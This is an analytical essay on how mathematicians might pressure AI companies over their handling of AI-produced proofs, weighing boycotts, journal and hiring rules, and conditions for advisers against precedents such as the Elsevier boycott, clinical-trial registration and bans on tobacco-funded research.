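Most of these boycotters kept talking to the institution they were boycotting. Walsh had contacted KAIST before announcing a boycott, and the signatories responded to its president's answer within days. After the break with Elsevier, MacKie-Mason said UC was open to an agreement that met its goals. Greg Martin described "a flurry of communication back and forth" between Elsevier and his editorial board during the boycott's first year. When Elsevier updated its letter to mathematicians, Gowers was still refusing to work for the company, but he answered it in *Elsevier’s recent update to its letter to the mathematical community*. He went through the company's promises and told it what better practice would be, explaining that he would judge each promise by whether it reduced bundling.

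In February 2012, Ziegler was one of the 34 mathematicians who signed the statement explaining why researchers should stop working for Elsevier. Eleven years later, as president of the Free University of Berlin, he led the negotiations that brought Germany back into an agreement with Elsevier. In HRK's *The DEAL Consortium and Elsevier Announce Transformative Open Access Agreement for Germany* (2023), he credited the result to "persistent effort and a shared commitment to open science".

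Withholding work is therefore different from refusing to talk, although AHM's pledge comes close to combining them because it covers consultation as well as labour. A conditional boycott requires some communication, because the company has to learn what would end it and the boycotters have to judge whether an offer is good enough. They can do this without advising the company. UC's negotiators spent months telling Elsevier what they would sign, but left Elsevier to work out how to run its business on those terms.

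## What AI companies still need from scientists

Elsevier sold articles that researchers wrote, refereed and edited, so it was easy to see what the company would lose if they stopped. It is less obvious what an AI company loses when a mathematician refuses to help. By late 2026, OpenAI and its rivals were using their own models to get some of what they had sought from mathematicians a year earlier. The companies still wanted a good reputation and explanations of their results, but mathematicians could not easily withhold the explanations.

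### Recruits, test problems and checking

AI companies want to hire mathematicians, including famous ones. In July, at the ceremony where he received a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would soon join OpenAI, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. He was going to work on AI safety, so OpenAI was not hiring him mainly to prove theorems.

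The companies may not need many people for that. Over the summer an Anthropic employee told an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. After repeated prompts such as "keep going", Claude found something new about a related problem. The Washington Post gave this as an example of what people without formal training in mathematics can now do. In November a mathematician on Anthropic's staff announced that he had solved the Riemann hypothesis itself with Claude's help, as Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported. The mathematician's guidance may explain the later result, or Claude may have improved in between. Either way, the work came from inside the company, and an outsider's refusal to help would probably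 not have prevented it.

A few well-known recruits are a poor guide to how many mathematicians AI companies employ, but the companies may not need many. OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt to a single agent. A company that works this way might want a few dozen mathematicians, and if it can pay far more than a university, it will find them even if a thousand others refuse.

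In 2025 the companies needed outsiders to write hard test problems. Scientific American reported that thirty leading mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley that spring setting problems for o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Epoch AI was paying others to write problems for FrontierMath. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025), a post on Woit's blog, criticized such meetings for being closed to the public and noted that exaggerated quotations from them had spread on social media while mathematicians' considered opinions were missing.

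In February 2026 some mathematicians set AI models a test of their own. They posted lemmas, the small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result, with proofs that stayed encrypted until 13 February. One mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* did not expect AI's greatest effect on mathematics that year to come from solving big open problems. Three months later OpenAI announced the unit-distance result. The companies now test their models on famous open problems, which anyone can look up, so they lose very little if mathematicians refuse to write new ones.

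An AI company that can supply a formal proof doesn't need a referee to look for mistakes in it. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, the mathematician Emily Riehl described an argument that her colleagues should throw an AI model's informal proof "in the garbage" and ask for a formal one. Companies still need people to check results that lack a formal proof. On 1 September the organisers of the Caltech Mathathon (2026), a student contest, included an answer to a 78-year-old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere in their website's list of AI's recent successes, but marked it "unverified".

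Someone also has to judge whether the theorem the computer checked is the one mathematicians cared about, as the quarrel over the outside force in the Navier–Stokes proof showed. But a few specialists can do this without the company's invitation once a proof is public.

### Explanation

Companies find it harder to replace the people who explain a proof. Melanie Matchett Wood helped write the human version of the unit-distance proof before she joined AGMAI. She told The Washington Post in August that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at too much length and rush through the hard parts, because they cannot quite identify which are hard.

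OpenAI's August result in group theory, the first example of a non-sofic group, shows what people can add. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, whose earlier papers the result relied on, quickly wrote a new paper that simplified and extended OpenAI's argument. Thom praised the model's problem-solving but said that the new concepts emerged from "the engagement of humans with the proof".

People in the industry disagree about how much it matters whether mathematicians understand machine proofs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Post that mathematics "is only interesting insofar as mathematicians are learning from it", and in October his company asked its "shepherds" to organise that learning. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in his response on Proofs and Prompts, called understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and thought that mathematicians could build on formally verified machine proofs without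 it. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay weak elsewhere. If AI also becomes good at explaining proofs, the companies' need for human explainers will be temporary.

Mathematicians can hardly use this need to bargain, even while it lasts. Kun and Thom presumably simplified the proof because they wanted to understand a question they had worked on for years, and OpenAI benefited for free. If they hadn't, OpenAI would still have had its headlines, but group theorists would have lacked a clearer argument. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, one of the organisers of the Leiden Declaration, said that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. So if mathematicians refused to explain OpenAI's proofs, its results might eventually become less important, but the mathematicians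 would suffer first.

Scientists could instead withhold an explanation until after the announcement, which would sacrifice less. If the companion paper to the unit-distance result had appeared six months later, it would have been just as useful to mathematicians but much less useful to OpenAI.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect society to go on needing people to choose questions, interpret results and teach, even if AI does most of the proving. They may well be right, but this gives mathematicians less leverage over OpenAI than it might seem, because a shortage of teachers would be a problem for students and universities rather than for OpenAI.

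### Unpublished ideas

Mathematicians can still withhold their unpublished work from AI companies, though they cannot take back the published papers that the companies have used to train their models. The companies have a reason to want the unpublished work, because training a model on mathematics also improves its general reasoning, according to *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a post on Michael Harris's blog. OpenAI had already conceded that it might have benefited in this way from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products.

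A mathematician could withhold her drafts from AI companies by keeping AI out of her research or by using AI that the companies do not run. Terence Tao has demonstrated Open Math OS, a platform from a non-profit he founded, which offers mathematicians open-source models and computing power. UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* linked such projects to worries about how companies handle research data. If enough mathematicians switched, the companies would lose customers as well as drafts.

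Hiding ideas from everybody would be a much worse way to keep them from the companies. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, worried that mathematicians already have a reason not to share proof sketches, because somebody with a language model might finish the proof first. Chu thought people would either rush out poor papers or develop whole theories alone. Withholding one seminar talk would make no difference to OpenAI, but it might be a loss to the people who would have attended.

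### Prestige and public trust

Drew Sutherland of MIT told the Post that some AI companies had chosen mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". The *Leiden Declaration* objects to companies using mathematical tasks to advertise how well their products reason. But companies don't need mathematicians' permission to do this. The Riemann hypothesis was famous long before Anthropic was founded, and a boycott would not have changed that.

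AI companies may need more help from scientists to gain prestige as they run out of famous problems to solve. Newspapers readily reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But when a model settles a question that few people outside one speciality have heard of, someone respected has to explain to reporters why it matters, and the company's own employees are not the most convincing people to do that.

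Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported OpenAI's gift to the Simons Foundation on 16 October, ten days after the release of the 722 papers. The gift shows that OpenAI wanted mathematicians' goodwill, but not that it would give up anything important to get it, since it had spent millions on Navier–Stokes alone.

### The Caltech Mathathon

In September OpenAI gave up its sponsorship of a hackathon after mathematicians protested. A group of Caltech undergraduates had planned the event, which they called the first hackathon devoted to research-level mathematics. A hundred teams would compete over 40 hours, working on open problems with the latest AI models. At the beginning of September the organisers had scheduled it for 9–11 October and listed ten supporters, including Anthropic and a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency.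 OpenAI joined later, and the start moved to 30 October. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $2 million in credits for using AI models, or $20,000 for each team.

On 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, current and former Caltech mathematicians published an *Open Letter about the Mathathon*. Chu was the first signatory, and hundreds of mathematicians signed, according to *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*, an episode of the education podcast Learning Curve. The signatories included Francesco Fournier-Facio and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze.

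The signatories objected that inexperienced students would quickly produce AI-generated results that other mathematicians would have to check. "This labor goes uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged," they wrote of the work that companies' announcements already created. They thought that forty hours was too short to understand a research problem properly, and that AI companies would take credit for talented students' efforts. They pointed out that no realistic future would give every mathematician $20,000 in credits to prove a result. Some of them had already suggested ways to restructure the contest and disliked the organisers' response, so the signatories asked the organisers to suspend the contest.

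The organisers had foreseen part of the problem, so they would require teams to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge whether the students understood them. They would also withhold some prizes until the mathematical community had verified the work. These rules would discourage careless proofs, but they still relied on the labour the signatories were complaining about.

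OpenAI withdrew the next day. Its research lead, Dan Roberts, said on X that it had acted "after considering concerns raised by members of the mathematics community". McKay (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'* that the contest's website still listed Anthropic as a top sponsor. The students replied to the letter on the day OpenAI withdrew. According to Phoenix Technology, a Chinese news site that summarised Business Insider's coverage, they had not meant to cause such a stir and hoped events like theirs would keep young people enthusiastic about mathematics.

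The protest influenced OpenAI, since the company cited mathematicians' concerns. The letter was probably not the only reason OpenAI withdrew, because it was also facing Buckmaster's allegations that week. Withdrawing was also easy, since it saved the company some credits and removed it from an embarrassing story without requiring any change in how it produced or released mathematics. Four weeks later, OpenAI published 722 papers at once.

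The signatories had asked the students to suspend the contest, but the students did not do so. The day after OpenAI left, the first round was still scheduled for 30 October. The contest's website later carried the joint name of Caltech and SAIR, a foundation, which suggests that the organisers had found a new partner. The letter had criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic, which stayed, no longer had to share top billing with its chief rival and got more of the publicity.

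The signatories warned that taking part "could plausibly negatively impact the future reputations of participants". This argument deserves some suspicion because many of them were professors, who help decide whom universities admit and hire, so they could make the prediction come true. An undergraduate could reasonably have read it as a threat, even though the signatories probably meant it as a warning.

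### AHM's pledge as leverage

AHM's pledge leaves the companies much of what they want, although it sounds comprehensive. The table lists what a member withholds and rates how easily a company could manage without it in late 2026. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| What a company wants | How easily it can replace a refuser | What an AHM member withholds |
|---|---|---|
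| Recruits | Easily, apart from a few exceptional people | Her labour |
| Test problems | Very easily, by using open problems | Problems written for the company |
| Checking | Easily, if it has a formal proof | Checking done for the company |
| Explanation | With difficulty, for now | Explanations written for the company, but not her own papers about its results |
| Unpublished ideas | Easily, from other users | Nothing, unless she keeps AI out of her research |
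| Prestige | Easily, while famous problems remain | Praise and public appearances |
| Public trust | Easily if a few respected people accept, with difficulty if nearly all refuse | Her name |

A thousand refusals therefore put little pressure on OpenAI. The company could not end them by behaving better, because the pledge has no condition for ending it. When the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians in October to stop working with OpenAI, it did not say what would allow them to resume.

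Some other opponents of the companies have been a little more specific. When OpenAI announced the non-sofic group in August, Tasmin Chu, in *Mathematicians need to act*, urged colleagues not to collaborate with AI companies "for the foreseeable future". She has also called for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, according to *News, rumors, gossip*, another post on Harris's blog. A company would at least know how to satisfy that demand. But OpenAI has already refused AGMAI's narrower request to stop testing internal models on advanced problems, so a boycott that ended only with a moratorium would almost certainly fail.

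Members of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) can fairly answer that they never meant to bargain. The association's stated aim is to keep the mathematical community independent of corporate interests. In its founding announcement, it invited people who had discussed these issues in their departments, and editors whose journals were struggling with AI-generated submissions. Membership is open only to people in mathematical research, from graduate students upwards. Members must tell their collaborators about the pledge, so a co-author who wants to paste chatbot text into a joint paper will have to discuss it with them. A doctoral student who avoids AI can find hundreds of colleagues on the public list who do the same.

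If this is the purpose, a condition for ending the pledge would be out of place. A department that stops hiring people based on AI-written papers doesn't intend to start again when OpenAI improves its citations. People should then judge AHM by what happens in departments and journals, where most of its work remains to be done. As Actu Alt Plus pointed out, joining means publicly signing a pledge that is not a rule of any journal or university.

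This is a good defence of the pledge, but it means AHM can no longer claim leverage over OpenAI. When AHM makes demands, it must rely on being right and on persuading other people to care. The October statement is also hard to reconcile with this defence. It urged all mathematicians to stop working with one named company the day after that company did something objectionable. That looks very much like a sanction, and a sanction works better when the company knows how to end it.

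### Whether others take the refusers' place

Scientists who refuse may also leave the work with AI companies to colleagues who object less. Etingof and Gerovitch write that "there is no button to opt out" of AI's effects on mathematics. They respect colleagues who choose not to use AI, but they think mathematicians are unlikely to stop its development or even slow it down much, and can influence it constructively. They welcomed AGMAI as one way to do so.

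Being replaced matters more for an adviser than for an employee. If a mathematician turns down a job at OpenAI and someone equally good takes it, the company does much the same work, and she has kept out of something she thinks is wrong. If she turns down an advisory role, her replacement may give different advice. Suppose that 100 mathematicians are eminent enough to advise OpenAI, and 30 of them want it to stop testing its models on open problems. A panel of nine chosen at random would include 2.7 of these critics on average. If 20 of the critics refuse on principle, 10 remain among 80 candidates, and the average falls to 1.1. The refusals would make the panel friendlier to OpenAI even though the company had not selected for friendliness.

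The real panel was better than this suggests. AGMAI formed nine days after AHM announced itself, and it still opened its advice by asking companies to stop. Panel members are not picked at random, and OpenAI did not choose all of these, since Hairer says the company had not initially contacted every member. A panel may also need only two or three determined critics to put an objection in writing, and a fourth adds much less than the first. The danger of replacement is therefore a reason for some critics, but not all, to accept an invitation. AGMAI has only nine seats, so most of AHM's thousand members could not have joined it. The pledge would do harm mainly if it ruled out the few critics whom a company or its advisers would have invited.

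Critics who accept AI companies' invitations may still have little influence. About 40 people, including Kra, attended a meeting on the future of mathematics at OpenAI's offices in early August. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk there called "The End of Mathematics", about a future in which human expertise disappears. In September OpenAI rushed out its Navier–Stokes proof anyway. Etingof and Gerovitch are also pessimistic about slowing AI down. If they are right, a mathematician who refuses to advise gives up some say over citations, exposition and how companies release their results, but very little over whether companies keep producing them.

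## Rules scientists can enforce without the companies' consent

A mathematician who will neither work for OpenAI nor advise it may still edit a journal, judge a prize or help her department choose whom to hire. In each role, she can set conditions for anyone who wants recognition from mathematicians, whether or not a company consults her. Publishing those conditions also answers Hairer's question by specifying what better practice would be. Medical editors set such a condition in 2005, and drug companies disclosed thousands of trials within months.

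### How medical editors made companies register trials

Organisers register a clinical trial by recording in a public database what they are testing and which outcome they will judge it by, ideally before they enrol the first patient. Other researchers can then notice if the results never appear, or if the organisers switch to a more favourable outcome after seeing the data. Researchers had called for such openness for more than thirty years, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, an article about the editors' committee that finally required it. By 2004, undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx had alarmed the public as well.

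A 1997 American law required companies to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, but only if they ran those trials under an application to the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced a wider rule. Its members' journals would not publish a trial unless the organisers had registered it in a free public database that belonged to a non-profit body. From July 2005, organisers had to register new trials before enrolling patients. Organisers of trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. At first the only database that qualified was ClinicalTrials.gov, which belongs to the US National Library of Medicine.

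Bhatt (2008) recalled in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers initially resisted because they feared registration would be a burden and stifle competition. But most large companies were soon registering trials in bulk. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) gives the number of entries before and after the deadline. The last three rows of the table leave out studies that only observed patients.

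| Entries in the database | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials registered by companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies | 273 | 4,825 |
| Trials registered by American government agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |

The total rose by 73 per cent in under five months, and the editors' rule is by far the best explanation. Registrations surged in the weeks around the deadline. Companies also registered far more studies that they were not running under an FDA application (1,348 in October, compared with 77 in May), and the 1997 law did not cover those studies. A Japanese registry had a similar peak that September, although monthly registrations there then stayed low for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*.

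The editors had leverage that AHM lacks. Drug companies want doctors to read about their products in leading journals, and because several of those journals acted together, a company could not simply take its paper to a rival journal. Filling in a form also costs very little compared with running a trial, and the companies knew exactly what the editors required.

Some companies disclosed as little as they could. In May, Merck was using vague terms such as "investigational drug" to describe the treatment in 120 of its 132 drug trials. By October it did so in only one of 184. The editors also wanted to know each trial's main outcome, but the database let companies leave that field blank. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 new trials, while Novartis did so for 8 of 239.

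### Late registrations and missing results

Over the next decade, researchers complied less well than seemed likely after the first months. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, pooled 40 studies of 8,773 published trials. They estimated that organisers had registered 53 per cent of trials, but only 20 per cent in advance. Registering late defeats much of the purpose, because organisers who know the results can record whichever outcome turned out best. Still, the share of trials registered rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to 52 per cent in 2015.

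Even the journals that made the rule did not enforce it strictly. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* examined trials that these journals published in the first two and a half years. In 17 per cent of them, the organisers had substantially changed the main outcome between registering the trial and publishing it.

In 2007 Congress passed a stronger law, which also required organisers to post their results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* compared trials supporting the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law applied. The share that companies registered rose from 64 to 100 per cent, and the share with posted results rose from 10 to 100 per cent. Of the trials before the law, 29 failed to show a clear benefit. Companies left 10 of these unpublished and described 7 others misleadingly. There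 were only 6 such trials after the law, but all were published, and one was described misleadingly.

Those were trials that companies needed the FDA to accept. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Organisers had reported results for 64 per cent of the trials, including 41 per cent on time, and the researchers blamed weak enforcement. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-government organisers. In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report and asked them to comply voluntarily. About 30 per cent of the studies very likely to fall under the law still had no results posted, according to the FDA (2026). Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters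 to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the agency sent formal letters to two companies in October.

The editors nonetheless changed what researchers consider normal. By July 2024 the database listed more than 500,000 studies, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the American legal requirement does not apply to most of them.

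### Journals that refuse tobacco-funded research

Some medical journals refuse a paper because of who funded the research, whatever its quality. The journals of the American Thoracic Society have refused tobacco-funded work since 1995. The PLoS Medicine Editors (2010) adopted the same policy in *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers*, for two main reasons. They thought a company whose product has no possible health benefit could not have a health aim, so its health research was "essentially advertising". They also pointed to the industry's long record of distorting the science of smoking. In addition, the journal charges research funders for publication, so each such paper would have brought it tobacco money.

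Opponents called such bans censorship. Jeff Stier of the American Council on Science and Health told the Los Angeles Times that the editors were admitting they could no longer evaluate science (Maugh, 2010, *Another journal refuses tobacco-sponsored research*). Other editors asked why they should single out tobacco when food and drug companies also have a stake in the research they fund. The BMJ's editor had written in 2003 that "A ban would be antiscience."

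Ten years later The BMJ and three sister journals banned research funded by the tobacco industry. Godlee, Malone and colleagues (2014), in *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry*, argued that disclosure and peer review were not enough, because referees often cannot detect the bias a funder introduces. The evidence on drug trials supports them, since sponsored trials pass the usual quality checks and still favour the sponsor more often than other trials do.

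That argument is much weaker for AI mathematics. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the theorem is true whoever paid for it. The worry about advertising is more relevant, but a journal that rejected correct proofs because OpenAI produced them would also keep useful theorems from its readers. And a ban on everything a company funds gives it no reason to behave better, whereas drug companies could still publish in the journals if they followed the registration rule.

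Bans are also easy to avoid. PLoS Medicine had never published a tobacco-funded paper before its ban, so the ban changed little. BMJ Group's *Tobacco policy* says a later check of 40 medical journals found that only 8 had a ban. Tobacco companies had also funded front groups and moved into medical businesses, so editors struggled to tell where money came from. In 2024 BMJ Group extended its policy to authors with personal financial ties to the industry.

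### What the Leiden Declaration recommends

Mathematicians have written many recommendations on AI but have turned fewer of them into rules. The best-known recommendations are in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which has 11 for individuals, 8 for mathematical organisations and research funders, and 4 for policymakers. Michael Harris, one of its 16 authors, wrote on his blog Silicon Reckoner that their relations to AI were "extremely varied". Another, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told Sloman that no other text so short had involved so much debate. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and the Edinburgh Mathematical Society welcomed it. About 3,000 people had signed it by August, according to *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026).

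The working group wants individual mathematicians to disclose the AI tools and computing they use. They should not credit an AI system as an author, and they remain responsible for every error and missing citation. If a model supplies an idea, they should look for its source and say in the paper if they cannot find one. The group also asks them to consider whether a non-commercial tool would do, even if it takes longer, and to enter outside partnerships only where these respect the declaration's values. AHM and AGMAI could both claim to follow the last recommendation, since they disagree about which partnerships meet it.

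The group asks mathematical societies to take the lead in writing policies for journals and referees. For AI-produced results, these might require a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or an outside review before submission. The group also asks societies to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases only as a supplement. It wants them to draft licensing agreements that let authors keep their work out of training data, arrange legal help for mathematicians who negotiate with companies, and support public laboratories that are financially independent of industry.

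The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, liked the group's account of mathematicians' values but thought its recommendations did more to preserve the culture of mathematics than those values. The group's insistence on peer-reviewed publication is open to this criticism. The value behind peer review is careful scrutiny, and specialists can scrutinise a proof on a public website as well as in a journal. But scrutiny on a website depends on specialists choosing to make time for it, whereas a journal's editor must find a reviewer before the paper can appear.

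### Rules already in force

Many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, as the Leiden working group acknowledged. In January 2023, arXiv, the free online archive where mathematicians post most of their papers, told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and not to list such a tool as an author. It also reminded them that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. Somebody would therefore have to take responsibility for each of OpenAI's 722 papers before the company could post them there, a condition that GitHub, where OpenAI put them, does not set.

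The Clay Mathematics Institute acts far more slowly than the companies. Under rules revised in 2018, it considers awarding a Millennium Prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted the solution. These conditions protect the prize from hasty claims, but they put no pressure on OpenAI, which does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

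Maintainers of shared libraries of formal proofs can also decline a proof that is correct but badly organised. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that AI-written formal proofs often cannot go into mathlib, the main library for Lean, because they do not follow the conventions that make results reusable. Companies that want others to build on their proofs therefore have some incentive to organise them better, but they can still announce a proof that mathlib's maintainers would reject.

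### Hiring and credit

Members of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) may have more influence through its working groups on journals, hiring and teaching than through refusing to work for OpenAI. An editor who belongs to AHM can persuade her board to adopt a rule that binds every author who submits a paper, including those who disagree with the pledge. Nobody can free-ride on such a rule as researchers did on the boycott of Elsevier.

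Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss what departments should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from giving most credit to whoever first proves a result, particularly when someone could easily get the proof from an AI model. It recommends that departments instead give more credit for good questions, clear explanations, formal proofs and the upkeep of shared resources, and that they value an independent proof or partial progress even if an AI model has produced the same thing.

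This would help a doctoral student whose thesis problem OpenAI solves a month before she finishes. Under the old custom, she loses because OpenAI solved it first. If her department follows the summit's advice, it will still count what she learned and proved for herself, and it may hire her because she can explain the machine's proof. The department does not need OpenAI's agreement to do this. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft from the Netherlands circulated in November, likewise proposes a higher status for people who digest and communicate AI-assisted results.

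The Harvard participants also suggested that departments consider accepting research statements that do not mention future plans, presumably because some applicants fear that a reader with a powerful model will finish the work first. They said that if a paper does not state who did what, its authors should collectively understand it in detail and take responsibility for it, even if a computer has checked the proof.

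Mathematicians on both sides of the dispute could vote for most of these changes. The summit also recommended partnerships with industry, which AHM's members would reject, but it asked mathematicians to preserve ways of contributing without AI. A department can adopt the new hiring criteria without taking a side.

These rules constrain academics most, because academics need jobs and publications. In 2005, trial registrations from universities and similar bodies rose almost eighteenfold, while those from companies slightly more than doubled. A postdoc who fails to disclose her use of AI could lose a publication, but OpenAI could ignore the same rule and still announce its theorem.

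### The recognition AI companies look for

Google DeepMind has sought recognition from journals, but AlphaProof's methods appeared in one more than a year after the company announced the system. A rejection at that point could have embarrassed the company, but it could not have undone the publicity the announcement had already brought.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, gave AI companies a faster way to gain recognition in July 2025. Google DeepMind had the contest's own graders mark its model's answers, and they confirmed a gold-medal score. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers and announced the same score two days before DeepMind did. The official marks made DeepMind's result more credible, but OpenAI got attention without them.

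In 2026 OpenAI sought recognition mainly from individual experts. It printed mathematicians' praise for the unit-distance proof, asked "shepherds" to interpret its October discoveries, and had a committee examine the Yang–Mills proof. An expert can give this recognition within days, and no journal or society decides whether she does. She can set a condition, for example by telling reporters that she will not comment on a proof until the full text is public and cites its sources. That would have little effect if the next expert a reporter calls is willing to comment anyway.

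Journals have far less leverage over AI companies than they had over drug companies. A drug company has to convince doctors, who look to journals for evidence, whereas OpenAI has to convince customers and investors, most of whom will never read a mathematics journal. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, faster than any journal could have refereed the paper.

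Mathematicians could still borrow the idea of registration. Before using a model on an open problem, a company or researcher would enter the problem, the date and the model in a public register, and later report whether the attempt succeeded. Readers would then learn about the failures, which AGMAI wanted companies to disclose. Companies would worry about competition, as drug companies did, because a public entry would invite rivals to try the same problem. The register could keep entries sealed until the work was finished, as mathematicians encrypted their proofs for the test they set AI models in February. Dated entries might also help settle disputes over who started first. Journals could require registration from authors who submit AI proofs, but a company that publishes on its own website would register only if it wanted to or if a government required it.

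### Asking governments to make the rules binding

The Leiden working group asked policymakers to strengthen authors' legal rights, regulate the AI industry and invest in public computing. It also urged them to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. A government can fine or restrict a company even if the company wants nothing from journals, so mathematicians who take this route have to persuade lawmakers but don't need leverage over the company themselves.

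Governments have sometimes listened to scientists who had no inside knowledge of a company. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two university chemists, used their understanding of the atmosphere to warn that the CFC gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this, but in 1978 the American government banned most CFC sprays.

In the dispute over clinical trials, the critics' problem was that they could not tell what companies were hiding, so they asked for disclosure. Members of Congress introduced bills on access to trial information in February and June 2005, as the editors' deadline approached, and Congress passed its stronger law two years later. But researchers had by then been asking for decades, and lawmakers paid attention only after the public became alarmed about the safety of widely used drugs.

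Companies lobby governments too, often with more success. The editorial announcing PLoS Medicine's ban described a study of over 700 internal documents from British American Tobacco. The company had organised a network of businesses, which won changes to the European Union's treaty that let policymakers reduce the burden of regulation on business. The researchers could read the documents because lawsuits had forced their release. An adviser who sees a company's plans in confidence may know as much but cannot publish them.

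Mathematicians can tell lawmakers whether a celebrated proof is as original as a company claims, but they cannot judge an internal model's abilities unless the company lets them test it. Their strongest request to a government is therefore for disclosure, which they can justify without having seen anything secret. Lawmakers are unlikely to act over missing citations alone, which harm far fewer people than a dangerous painkiller does. They may care more about a register of attempted problems, because unreleased models' successes and failures on hard mathematics are also evidence of how capable those models have become.

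## Terms that let advisers criticise, and pressure from those who refuse

Anyone who wants to know what an AI company's unreleased models can do has to get inside the company or rely on somebody who has. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman considered what makes an organisation listen to its critics, who can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice").

Nigeria's railways ran badly even though customers could send their goods by lorry instead, and Hirschman concluded that the lorries had made the problem worse. The customers who cared most about good service left first, so hardly anyone remained to complain loudly, and public money covered the lost revenue. OpenAI would be in a similar position if every mathematician who objected to its conduct joined the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) and only the company's admirers agreed to advise it.

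But Hirschman argued that managers take a complaint more seriously when they believe the person making it might leave. They have less reason to please someone who will stay whatever happens, or someone who has left for good.

He thought that well-meaning people often failed to make this threat believable. His example came from James Thomson, a former American official, who described the men in President Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War. They kept objecting but stayed in their jobs because they believed they could do more good inside. When one of them, Bill Moyers, arrived at a meeting, Johnson would greet him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Once everyone expected the doubters to object and stay, their objections became a routine part of meetings and did not stop the bombing.

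AGMAI's members could end up playing the same role. They asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on internal models, and OpenAI carried on. If they repeat the request after every release and keep advising, OpenAI will learn that it can safely ignore them.

### What an adviser needs

An adviser can threaten to leave only if she can afford to, which is a good reason to refuse payment. If the company pays her salary, it knows how much she would lose by resigning. But somebody still has to support unpaid work. Hairer explained that the Institute for Advanced Study gives AGMAI technical, legal and communications help. A group that spent months examining a company's internal data would need donors to pay its staff.

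She also has to be free to publish, because a company can ignore private advice without consequence. A veto lets a company suppress a whole report, a right to redact lets it remove particular facts, and a waiting period only delays publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI asked outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before publishing them. A delay is sensible if an assessor has found a way to make a model reveal people's passwords, but less necessary if she has found that the company broke a promise.

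An adviser gains less from the freedom to publish if she knows nothing that the public doesn't. But companies share secrets only with people who agree to keep them, so she will usually have to accept some restrictions in return for evidence. She should then insist on the right to tell readers what kind of information she had to leave out.

A scientist who advises an AI company should keep a dated public record of her advice and the company's replies. If the company later mentions her name, readers can check whether it followed her advice.

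Finally, she should say in advance what would make her resign. Otherwise each disappointment may seem too small to justify leaving, and she may keep hoping that the next release will go better. AGMAI might announce that it will stop advising any company that claims its approval for something it opposed, or that releases major results three times in a row without properly crediting earlier work. The company would then know what it had to do, as Elsevier did when the Cell Press editors suspended their work, and the advisers would find it harder to make excuses for staying. A company could still do just enough to avoid a resignation.

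### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. During 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and gained much more access as the year went on.

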